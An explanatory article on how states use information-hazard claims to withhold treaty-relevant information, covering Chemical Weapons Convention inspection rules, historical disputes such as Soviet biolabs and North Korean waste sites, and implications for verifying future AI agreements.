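# Information-hazard claims as a pretext for withholding treaty-relevant information

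## What is an information-hazard claim in arms control?

An information-hazard claim, or hazard claim, is a party's statement that it must withhold information because disclosure would be dangerous. In arms control, the party is normally a state, and the information normally bears on whether that state is complying with its commitments, such as what a laboratory produces, how much of some material a plant holds, or what a locked room contains. Some of these claims are clearly justified. A working nuclear weapon design would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and no sensible treaty would require a state to publish one. Other claims hide prohibited work, and an outsider who sees only the refusal often can't tell the difference.

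Arms control treaties limit weapons, or the materials and activities that lead to them. They work only if each party can find out what the others are doing. A *declaration* is a state's formal report to a treaty body of its relevant sites, materials or activities. An *inspection* is a visit to a site to compare it with the declaration. The *inspectorate* is the treaty body's technical staff, who read the declarations and carry out the inspections.

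Who does the checking varies by treaty. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, complain that writers on AI mix up two models of nuclear verification. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects a state's civilian nuclear programme to try to detect in good time whether anyone has diverted enough material for a weapon. In the other, arms control proper, the parties agree on a protocol and judge for themselves whether the other side is following it. They may rely on very intrusive inspections, as under the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, or on remote sensing alone, as with the monitoring stations that detect nuclear tests.

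### What the term covers

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or helps someone to cause it. The definition covers only true information, so a state can claim an information hazard as a reason for withholding accurate information, but not for the separate offence of lying in its declaration.

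Several of Bostrom's subtypes fit arms control closely. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* can arise without such detail. The idea of using fission to make a bomb, or a demonstration that one is possible, may be enough for a developer who is ready to act on it. An *enemy hazard* is the risk that an adversary grows stronger by learning something, and Bostrom's standard example is national security.

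The definition covers harm to anyone, including wrongdoers, and a treaty body should be wary of that breadth. Bostrom remarks that a criminal faces an information hazard, from the criminal's own point of view, when someone might report his whereabouts to the police. The typology also includes *embarrassment hazard*, the distress or loss of reputation that follows when awkward facts come out. By that standard, a state with an undeclared weapons plant faces a serious information hazard every time it files a declaration. Showing that disclosure would hurt somebody is therefore easy and does little to justify withholding information. Bostrom expressly leaves aside how grave such harms are and how they weigh against the benefits of openness, which is most of what an adjudicator would want to know.

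A *pretext* is a hazard claim that a party makes to hide a breach or an embarrassment, whether or not a real hazard also exists. Suppose a state keeps genuine warhead drawings in the same building as an undeclared production line. It truthfully tells inspectors that the building contains dangerous designs, and uses this as grounds to keep them out of the entire building. Proof that the drawings exist wouldn't clear the state, because inspectors would still need to know whether the drawings explain the whole refusal.

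A state can use a hazard claim to refuse a visit or to redact a document. *Redaction* means removing passages from a document before someone else reads it and leaving the rest. Readers of a redacted report know that something is missing, unlike readers of a report with silent omissions. But as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Legal teams sometimes hide a damaging document among masses of irrelevant paper so that the other side can't find it before the trial. A state could do the same with a declaration, without removing anything or making a hazard claim.

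### Four grounds for withholding

States give different reasons for holding things back, and the reasons support different measures.

*National security* concerns what a particular adversary would gain. When two nuclear powers agree to dismantle warheads, inspectors must confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but precise readings of the material inside would help the rival work out the design. With an "information barrier", the instrument takes the sensitive reading internally and displays only a pass or a fail, so the inspectors get the fact they need for the treaty and the design stays secret.

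*Proliferation risk* is the risk that information will help those who don't yet have a weapon to acquire it. If inspectors find bomb drawings in the archive of a state that has given up its programme, the danger depends on how many people read the drawings and where the copies go, not on any hostility between that state and the inspectors' governments. The appropriate response is to restrict who can read the drawings, for instance to specialists from states that already have such weapons, and to seal the originals. Destroying the drawings unread, or refusing to admit that they exist, would go well beyond what the risk requires.

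*Commercial secrecy* protects an owner from competitors. Bostrom calls the threat to a firm's intellectual property an *intellectual property hazard*, and treats it as a special case of the risk that a competitor grows stronger by obtaining information. A chemical company might make a pesticide from an ingredient that could also be used to make a nerve agent. Inspectors need to know how much of the ingredient came in, how much the process used and what happened to the rest. They have little need to know which catalyst makes the company's process cheaper than its rivals'. The company should be satisfied if inspectors are bound to confidentiality and samples are analyzed at the plant, and its commercial interest gives it no reason to hide the quantities.

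*Physical danger to inspectors* differs from the other grounds because the harm comes from the place itself. Knowing about the place injures nobody, so this isn't an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. A bunker of leaking chemical shells is a fair reason to delay a visit, require protective suits or send in a camera first. Such a danger can justify keeping people out of a room until somebody has made it safe, but it can't justify withholding the room's inventory or the camera's footage.

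A refusal that cites "safety and security" without specifying the harm could rest on any of these grounds, so the inspectorate cannot propose a less restrictive measure. Diplomats call inspection under negotiated limits *managed access*, and its terms depend on the grounds for the refusal.

### The public and the inspectorate

Keeping information from the public is different from keeping it from the inspectorate. Almost everything else about information-hazard claims depends on this distinction, which careless or dishonest claims tend to obscure.

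A state that publishes information makes it available to everyone, including the people it most fears, and can't undo this. It can instead disclose the information to a few named inspectors who owe a duty of secrecy and can read a document under supervision without keeping a copy. A sound argument against publishing a pathogen protocol may therefore give no reason to withhold it from inspectors. To justify withholding it, the state must also claim that the inspectors would leak it or that their knowing it is itself dangerous, and it should have to specify which and give reasons.

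Verification requires disclosure to inspectors, not to the public, so a treaty can function with every declaration confidential as long as someone independent reads them. Confidentiality may even improve the declarations. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, which found that members voiced less dissent and seemed to debate less well after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts. Setting interest rates differs from running a weapons laboratory, so the finding is only suggestive, but officials would plausibly tell an inspector things they would never put in a public report.

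The distinction is weaker when the inspectors work for a rival government, as Panda and McKeon's two models help to show. Inspectors from an international agency at least answer to a different body, although some may secretly report home and someone may steal the agency's files. Under a bilateral treaty like the INF Treaty, the inspectors worked for the rival government. A state that cites national security to withhold information from them is withholding it from the people who would benefit from having it. Keeping the information from the public does not protect that state. It needs an instrument that gives only a yes or a no, or a third party whom both sides trust. The proliferation and commercial grounds suffer much less from this problem, since a rival nuclear power already knows how to build a bomb and a foreign official is rarely a pesticide company's competitor.

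The other member states of a treaty are a larger audience than the inspectors and less bound to secrecy, but they vote on what to do about a violation. A report can be safe for inspectors to read but unsafe to circulate to every member government, so a state or treaty body that withholds information should specify whom it is withholding it from.

### Why AI raises the question

An agreement that limited AI development would almost certainly allow *exempt research*, meaning safety, defensive or evaluation work that resembles prohibited development. For example, a team might want to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Testing the model as released isn't enough, because a determined user might get more out of it. So the team trains the model further on biology, removes its tendency to refuse, gives it tools and records how well it does. During the test, the team has a more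 dangerous model, and a team that wanted such a model for its own sake would do much the same things on the same computers.

Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot by measuring material. If the uranium in a plant matches the plant's records, they have evidence that none was diverted, and they can get it without learning how to build a bomb. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI, and records of its use could show that a large training run took place, but not what the run was for. To tell an evaluation from a development project, an inspector would probably need the training data, the test results and some account of what happened to the model afterwards.

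That material is also what a laboratory would have the best reasons to protect. Test records may contain a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, or the steps at which the model's advice made a biological procedure succeed, and both are data hazards. Idea hazards are worse, because a training technique that makes models much more capable might fit into a few sentences, and a competent rival who heard them from an inspector could fill in the rest. The claim that inspectors themselves should not see something will therefore sometimes be true for AI, and more often than for a chemical plant, which also makes it a believable excuse for a state that has something to hide.

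### AI agreements as of December 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than this. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page text sets out four layers of checking for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

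- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports of all the others.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement, although Trump called it morally binding. Trump also spoke of a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The external auditor reports its findings to the company's own directors, though it slightly resembles an inspectorate. The accord is between one government and its domestic industry and gives other states no role.

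The main developments between states are a US–China dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced them on 26 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua confirmed both in *Urgent* (2026) and put the next round of talks in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw value in the working groups. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. A government that prefers not to disclose an event can therefore decide that it doesn't qualify as an incident, and then has no need to claim an information hazard.

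On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Information-hazard claims could well arise first in that exchange, because a good test for a dangerous capability partly describes the capability. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to the same outlet's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

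Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, amid what Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, called fresh friction over US restrictions on AI chips. The meeting added two points. Trump told NBC that the leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but conceded that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both sides keep to it, the agreement restricts only how armed forces use AI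 and doesn't cover the training of models.

None of these arrangements limits how far either country may develop AI or requires either to declare a data centre or admit an inspector. The politics don't suggest this will change soon. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

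## What do arms control treaties let a state keep back, and on what terms?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Any member may accuse another of a breach and request a *challenge inspection*, in which international inspectors visit the suspect site whether or not the accused state has declared it. The site could be a pesticide plant, but it could also be an air base or missile factory with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The negotiators therefore had to decide what a state could withhold from inspectors. Their rules are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes online as the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

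The inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and none may be a national of the accusing or the accused state. The accuser must specify its concern, including the treaty provisions at issue and the information behind the suspicion. The inspectors may collect only facts that bear on that concern, and a state that withholds something from them must make an effort to resolve the concern.

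The accused state has little chance of stopping the inspection in advance, so it has to protect any secrets during the inspection itself. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request within 12 hours, but only if 31 of its 41 members vote against it, and the accused state has no vote, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994).

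### The 108-hour clock

The state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. The deadlines then run from the team's arrival at the point of entry. For a site that the state has never declared, they are:

- 12 hours: the state must have begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- 24 hours: it must accept the perimeter that the accuser has drawn around the site, or propose another.
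- 36 hours: it must have brought the inspectors to the perimeter, where they may watch the exits and take air, soil and effluent samples.
- 108 hours: it must give them access inside the perimeter that the accuser requested.

The inspection itself may last 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. Declared plants get much less time to prepare. Inspectors must be inside a declared production or storage site within 27 hours of arrival, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the American government's commentary on the treaty.

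The two sides can spend much of the 108 hours arguing about the perimeter. The accuser must draw it at least ten metres outside any building, and it may not cut through an existing security enclosure. According to the American commentary, an accuser who could draw the line along a building's walls might turn a right to cross the line into a right to enter the building. A state that rejects the line may propose its own, which must enclose all of the original. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the state's line prevails. The state gains some distance this way, since the inspectors do their early sampling in a band outside the line, but it can't exclude any part of the site.

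Together, the 12 hours' notice and the 108 hours give a state up to five full days between learning which site is under suspicion and opening it. No one has to record what leaves the site during the first 24 hours, and the state may keep the log itself for up to a day after that. The exit checks also work better against chemicals than against information. Inspectors may examine departing vehicles, within negotiated limits, but they may not search people or personal cars. Anyone could therefore walk out with a laboratory notebook, while driving out a tanker of nerve agent would be risky once inspectors were at the gate.

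### What the state may cover, and what it owes

Paragraph 41 obliges the state to allow "the greatest degree of access" inside the perimeter. The state may take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures, and it may take whatever measures are necessary to protect national security. It may not invoke either provision to conceal activity that the treaty forbids.

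Paragraph 48 lists measures a state may use to protect sensitive installations and confidential data. Its staff may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases, they may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. Two further measures give the inspectors some evidence in place of the full view, but each has a weakness.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state may restrict the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present. Like the information barrier used on warheads, this keeps sensitive details secret, such as the recipe for a rocket fuel. But the restricted analysis covers only the chemicals on the treaty's three lists and their breakdown products. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon is much wider and includes unlisted toxic chemicals, so a state that had developed a new agent could pass a properly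 conducted test for the listed ones. The Senate committee saw a related problem in 1994 and urged the executive branch to seek procedures that would let inspectors record unlisted chemicals too, with extra protection for any confidential information they collected.

The other is *random selective access*, under which the inspectors may enter a given number or percentage of the buildings but choose which ones. Suppose a complex has 20 buildings, one of which hides a production line, and the state allows five visits. Inspectors choosing at random have only a one in four chance of finding it. Good intelligence raises the odds, and the state can't steer the inspectors away from the production line.

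A state that restricts access takes on duties in exchange. Under paragraph 42, if it gives less than full access to places, activities or information, it must make every reasonable effort to provide alternative means of resolving the accuser's concern. Under paragraph 49, it must make the same effort to show that anything it has covered or closed has no connection with the alleged breach. If inspectors suspect a plant of making nerve agent and its managers have shrouded a row of tanks, the managers might address the general concern with purchase records that account for every tonne of a suspect ingredient. They would still have to try to show that the tanks are unrelated, perhaps by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway, both of which paragraph 50 gives as examples.

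How strong these duties are depends on who interprets them, and the American commentary favours the inspected state. According to the commentary, a state needs a legitimate reason to invoke paragraph 41 but need not disclose it. The commentary also notes that "sensitive installation" is undefined, so a state can interpret the term broadly. Inspectors need the state's agreement for everything they do inside the perimeter, including sampling, interviews and photography, whereas in other inspections they have a general right to do these things. Paragraph 49 requires only reasonable effort, so a state can meet its obligation even if it tries and fails to show that a locked room has an innocent purpose.

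On that reading, the national security reservation comes close to a *self-judging clause*, an exception whose use only the invoking state may assess. It falls short of one because the text allows measures that "are necessary", which an outsider could in principle dispute, and because the duty to offer alternatives applies whatever the reason for the refusal. The ban on concealment is probably weaker than it looks, since proving a breach would require showing that the state was doing something prohibited, and the best evidence of that may be in the room it has closed to inspectors. The duty to offer alternatives is more useful to an inspector, who can see whether the state has offered any without knowing what is in the room.

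Paragraph 48 is narrower than the national security reservation because it protects only confidential information "not related to chemical weapons", such as details of a missile guidance system. A state can't rely on it to keep a method for making nerve agent from the inspectors, however dangerous disclosure would be, and would have to plead national security instead.

The treaty protects dangerous details mainly after the inspectors have seen them. The inspectors may not keep anything that turns out to be irrelevant. Their report describes the findings in general terms, and the Secretariat holds the detailed evidence under safeguards in an appendix. The accused state must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection, and it may identify confidential data unrelated to chemical weapons that it doesn't want circulated. But the Secretariat decides which changes to adopt,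 "using its own discretion". The state can't use this review to delay unfavorable findings, because a preliminary report goes to the accusing state and the Executive Council first.

The treaty's distinction between audiences and its choice of decision-maker are both sensible here. A state has a strong say over what inspectors see but much less over what they report. Inspectors can't force their way in, but they can tell the Executive Council that the state refused access. Their final report must also assess how much access and cooperation the state gave and how far this let them do their job.

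### Would inspectors learn too much?

American officials had some grounds for worrying about leaks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, analysed several mock inspections at industrial and government sites and concluded that inspectors could readily learn classified information. Kathleen Bailey of the laboratory described one experiment in which a team took samples only from outside a rocket propellant plant. Analysis of the samples revealed classified ingredients, including the compounds that control how fast the fuel burns.

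The executive branch told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the final treaty had largely dealt with these weaknesses. The committee was only partly persuaded and thought some loss of classified or commercial information was likely. A state can negotiate over sampling inside the perimeter, but inspectors have a right to take samples at the perimeter, which is roughly what the mock inspectors had done.

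A trial inspection at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana in 1990 produced weaker evidence. The company put one of its own chemical engineers, who didn't know the plant, on the inspection team and asked him to gather as many trade secrets as he could. He worked out some details of the production process from the equipment and the records. But real inspectors would have found it harder, because he had two and a half days to spy, no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues.

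These results justify precautions at particular points, such as limits on how a laboratory may analyse a sample. They don't show that a state ever needs to keep inspectors away from a whole site, and British trials suggest that it doesn't. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, summarised the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew from exercises at government facilities. The exercises had focused on protecting national security and intelligence information. Walker found that, with careful preparation, the owners could give some form of access to any building, however sensitive.

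Trial inspections up to then had used teams of about ten, but a large military or industrial site could need many more inspectors. "Some form of access" might also mean only a look from the doorway. American officials told the Senate committee that parts of certain US facilities were closed to inspectors for national security reasons. This is consistent with Walker's finding if the rest of the building stays open. The officials also promised to restrict access only as a last resort and to offer alternative means whenever they did.

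### The American right to refuse

In 1984 Vice President George Bush proposed in Geneva that challenge inspections for chemical weapons be allowed at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal. In 1998 Congress passed the law that put the resulting treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, into effect in the United States, and included a right of refusal for the president. The one-sentence provision, section 6727 of title 22 in the US Code's *National security exception* (2015), begins with a phrase about consistency with the goal of eliminating chemical weapons. It then lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility after deciding that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. The wording was unchanged in the January 2026 version of *National security exception*.

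The statute differs from paragraph 41 in almost every important respect. The treaty lets a state take *necessary* measures during an inspection, while the statute lets a president block any inspection that he or she thinks *may* pose a threat. The section contains no duty to offer alternative means or to show that the facility is not being used to breach the treaty, and it does not ban using the power to conceal a breach. Its opening phrase about eliminating chemical weapons limits the power somewhat, but the president alone applies that limit.

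When a state closes one building, inspectors can still watch the exits and sample the soil at the perimeter, and they still write an assessment of how the state cooperated. A complete refusal also removes these safeguards, so the other members would know little more than that the United States had refused.

Critics in both parties objected at the time. Senator Joseph Biden, a Democrat, told the Senate in May 1998 that "with few exceptions, denial of a duly authorized inspection would violate the convention" (Congressional Record, 1998). He expected China, Iran and others to seize on the precedent even if no president ever used the power. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, said the language directly contradicted the duty to accept challenge inspections. The arms control analyst Amy Smithson argued in *Still Rudderless*, her review of the treaty's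 first two years, that the exemption negated that duty everywhere in the country.

Congress couldn't cancel the duty, because a government's domestic law doesn't excuse it from a treaty. The statute determines only what a president may do under American law. But the critics' complaint still holds, because Congress had authorised in advance an act that would, in most cases, breach the treaty.

Smithson reported that some Clinton administration officials defended the exemption as boilerplate that would protect the country against frivolous requests, and that others thought it harmless because no president would ever invoke it.

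The worry about frivolous requests has some basis, since the Senate committee had concluded that the United States couldn't count on 31 other governments to block an unjustified inspection. But the United States had argued in the negotiations that such screening was unnecessary, because managed access would protect a state against malicious requests. The Executive Council can also treat abuse of the right to request inspections as a form of non-compliance. An accuser with a weak case would still take up the host's time and money, and a shutdown at a busy plant might be expensive, but the statute refers to threats to national security, not to nuisance.

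The Republican senator Pete Domenici had a reply to the claim that the power would go unused. If nobody meant to use the provision, he argued, it did nothing except encourage other countries to copy it. By 1999, there was more evidence that other countries would copy American exemptions in general than that they would copy this one. Smithson found that two states had told the head of the OPCW they would copy an American exemption, but they meant a separate rule in the same law, which forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The presidential power had not been tested. According to Tucker, no member requested a challenge inspection of any country in the treaty's first five years.

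A better defence comes from the Senate committee's report, which predates the statute. The committee read the treaty as already permitting the United States to deny access to "much or all of a facility" if access would endanger national security. If that is right, the statute mostly settles who in Washington decides. But the committee was describing refusals within managed access, where the duty to offer alternatives still applies, and Congress could have written that duty into the section in a few words. Biden supported the implementing act despite its faults. It was a compromise with the treaty's opponents, and without it the government couldn't compel chemical companies to supply the data for the declaration the United States was already required to make.

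### Rules that leave less to judge

The United States and the Soviet Union argued earlier over an open-ended secrecy rule. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance to the ground. This *telemetry* helps the other side estimate what the missile can carry and check it against treaty limits. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, let each side encrypt its telemetry except where encryption impeded verification, but it gave nobody the authority to rule on whether it did.

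In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule by encrypting too much. Soviet officials denied it and asked which measurements the Americans were missing. The Americans wouldn't tell them, because a list would have revealed what US intelligence could and couldn't intercept. Both governments were now withholding information on security grounds, and the United States couldn't prove its accusation without disclosing some of its own.

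The START I treaty of 1991 largely removed the argument over whether a particular encrypted signal had impeded verification. With narrow exceptions, each side had to broadcast its telemetry without encryption and hand over recordings afterwards. Encryption outside the exceptions was itself a breach, so neither side had to prove its effect. Each side therefore gave up data it would have preferred to keep, including data the other may not have needed.

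The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, lets a state under inspection close off sensitive places but caps the size of each closed area and their combined size. A false claim of sensitivity can therefore hide only a limited area. Inspectors can enforce the caps by measuring the closed areas on a map, without establishing the state's motive. The method suits land better than documents, because a cap on the number of redacted pages would do little good if the evidence of a breach were a single line.

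| Rule | Ground for withholding | Limit | Duty owed in return | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, paragraph 41 | National security | Measures must be necessary and may not conceal a breach | Offer alternative means; show that closed or covered items are innocent | The state, in negotiation with inspectors, who report on its cooperation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, paragraph 41 | Constitutional rights over property and searches | Greatest access those rights allow; no concealing a breach | The same | The state, under its own constitution |
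| Chemical Weapons Convention, paragraph 48 | Sensitive sites and confidential data | Data must be unrelated to chemical weapons | The same | The state, in negotiation with inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, paragraph 61 | Confidential data in the final report | Data must be unrelated to chemical weapons | Identify the data | The Technical Secretariat |
| 22 USC 6727 | Possible threat to US national security | Consistency with eliminating chemical weapons | None in the section | The US president |
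| SALT II | None required for encrypting telemetry | Encryption may not impede verification | None specific to encryption | Each side for itself |
| START I | Narrow exceptions only | Near-total ban on encryption | Broadcast telemetry and hand over recordings | Mostly fixed by the text |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Sensitive places in the inspection area | Caps on each closed area and on the total | Declare the closed areas | The state, within the caps |

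## How have states used such claims to avoid declarations and limit inspections?

Most of these rules let the state that holds the secret make the first judgment. Six disputes since 1991 show how states have used that freedom, but they can't be used to estimate how often states lie. False claims become famous when a defector or a war exposes them, whereas an honest explanation for a locked room, once an inspector accepts it, is recorded only in a confidential file. Successful lies are also missing because outsiders don't know about them.

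### Soviet biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It permits work on dangerous pathogens for protective purposes and has no inspectorate, so for years Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating it but could do little to confirm it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The American and British governments pressed Moscow for access, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites for about two days each.

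In Frontline's *Frank Malinoski*, Malinoski, an American medical researcher on the team, recalls the hosts saying that all their work served defence against biological attack. They said the aerosol tests were for developing detectors and the large fermenters were simply how Soviet institutes did things. But the hosts had stripped whole rooms of equipment, and they gave vague answers when the visitors asked what had been in an empty cold room two storeys high and about 40 feet square. The hosts also used up time. Soviet officials had stonewalled the team in London for two weeks in December, and Malinoski thought the Soviets knew that any long argument at one site would cut into the visit to the next.

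In Malinoski's account, the hosts obstructed the team by showing it empty rooms and calling their work "defensive". He doesn't mention them citing contamination or quarantine to keep people out, though either would have been an obvious excuse in buildings full of plague bacteria. The team's vaccines, antibiotics and containment suits would have weakened such an excuse. Malinoski was only one participant, so hosts at any of the four sites may have tried it without his mentioning it.

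On paper, the Soviet government had a reasonable case for secrecy. The convention allowed defensive research and did not require states to admit visitors, and even a genuine defensive programme has secrets, such as which vaccines fail against which strains. Some of the knowledge was also dangerous if it spread, and Malinoski himself feared that badly paid scientists would sell it abroad.

The team saw facilities that fitted this account poorly. One building at Obolensk, south of Moscow, had three floors for work on plague, and some fermenters stood a storey and a half high, while the American defensive programme needed only two buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland. At Koltsovo in Siberia, the visitors learned that staff were working with smallpox, which states had agreed through the World Health Organization to confine to one laboratory in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Scale alone didn't prove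 that the work was offensive, since a frightened state might spend heavily on defence, and Malinoski worked for the rival programme. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme and in 1992 publicly admitted that it had violated the convention. His admission showed that the claim of purely defensive work was false.

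In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's civilian biological sites, with sampling and interviews, and to work out terms for reciprocal visits to military ones. Teams visited several civilian plants in 1993 and 1994, but the military visits never took place because the three governments couldn't agree on the rules, including how to protect confidential information. Malinoski regarded the Russian demand for reciprocity as a stalling tactic. It probably was, but the other side can't easily call a demand for equal treatment unreasonable.

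Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials resumed saying that the Soviet programme had been strictly defensive. The military institutes remained closed to outsiders, so nobody outside Russia can verify what they do now.

### American biodefence projects

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange annual declarations, which are politically but not legally binding. Since 1991 the declarations have included a form on where defensive research happens, what it costs and roughly what it covers. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times reported three secret American projects that were missing from the declarations.

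In the first, Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency had a contractor build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. In the second, Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment and used it to produce a harmless relative of anthrax. In the third, Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported and that might defeat existing vaccines.

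Officials said all three were defensive research that the convention allowed, and they had good reasons for secrecy. Bacchus was meant to test whether intelligence agencies could detect a hidden germ factory from the signs it gives off. Anyone who read the results would know which signs to suppress. An attacker could have learned from the Jefferson results whether the American vaccine worked.

These are good reasons to withhold the results, but they don't explain why the declarations omitted the projects altogether. The form asked for an outline of the programme, and the government could have reported that it was studying foreign munitions without giving the design of a bomblet. It had also made no hazard claim that anyone could have challenged. Other states received an incomplete form, and the explanation came after a newspaper had found the gap.

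Six weeks earlier, on 25 July 2001, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added mandatory declarations and visits to the convention. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, told delegations in Geneva that the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and that redrafting could not fix it. He also argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats, an objection that didn't depend on secrecy and that some independent specialists shared. But officials told the New York Times that the United States had rejected the draft in significant part because it needed to keep projects like these secret.

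The hazard was real, but the public evidence is not enough to determine whether the projects were lawful. The convention exempts protective work with germs and toxins, but its ban on delivery devices designed for hostile use has no such exemption. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed over the bomblet, and no outside body examined it. Russian officials had called far larger facilities "defensive," and a foreign government that had only the American declarations would have had little basis for believing one country over the other.

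### North Korean waste sites

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in April 1992, and the country declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex to check this. Plutonium builds up americium as it ages, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had presented as the product.

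The discrepancy meant that North Korea might have more plutonium than it had declared, and finding the missing waste would help show how much. American satellite photographs suggested two places to look, and the agency asked to visit both and take samples. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme. Inspectors got a brief look at one building in 1992, but they couldn't examine what appeared in the photographs to be a buried lower level.

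On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a *special inspection*, a non-routine visit to places the state has not declared. The Board of Governors, the agency's body of member governments, examined the satellite photographs in closed session. On 25 February it decided that access to the two sites was essential and urgent, and called on North Korea to grant it without delay. The board did not accept the sites' military status as grounds for refusing access. The safeguards agreement did not exempt military-run sites, and the inspectors' own measurements had given them a reason to visit.

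North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), citing a large American and South Korean military exercise and the demand that it open military sites. On 1 April the board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, which in May asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal.

North Korea's best argument is that the request rested partly on photographs from a country with which it was still formally at war. If it had opened two military sites because of American intelligence, it could have expected requests to open more, and it could not check whether the photographs were a pretext for inspecting its defences. The argument would have been much stronger if the agency had relied on the photographs alone, but the agency also had samples that North Korea never convincingly explained. North Korea could have offered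 to let inspectors drill for waste under escort, with everything else covered.

A 1994 deal with the United States froze the Yongbyon reactor but postponed the inspections for years, and they never happened. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The claim that the two sites had nothing to do with nuclear work was very probably false. Nobody has proved it false, though, because the agency never took a sample at either site, and the later bombs don't show how much plutonium the country had separated by 1992.

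### Iraq's sensitive sites

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and longer-range missile programmes and to admit inspectors from a special commission, UNSCOM, anywhere in the country. This left Iraq no treaty clause to invoke, so it cited sovereignty and security. By 1996 the inspectors were investigating how Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes, and they sought access to the offices and barracks of the Republican Guard and the security services. Iraq turned them away. Iraqi officials said that these organisations protected President Saddam Hussein and that the inspectors might pass on what they saw to governments that wanted him dead.

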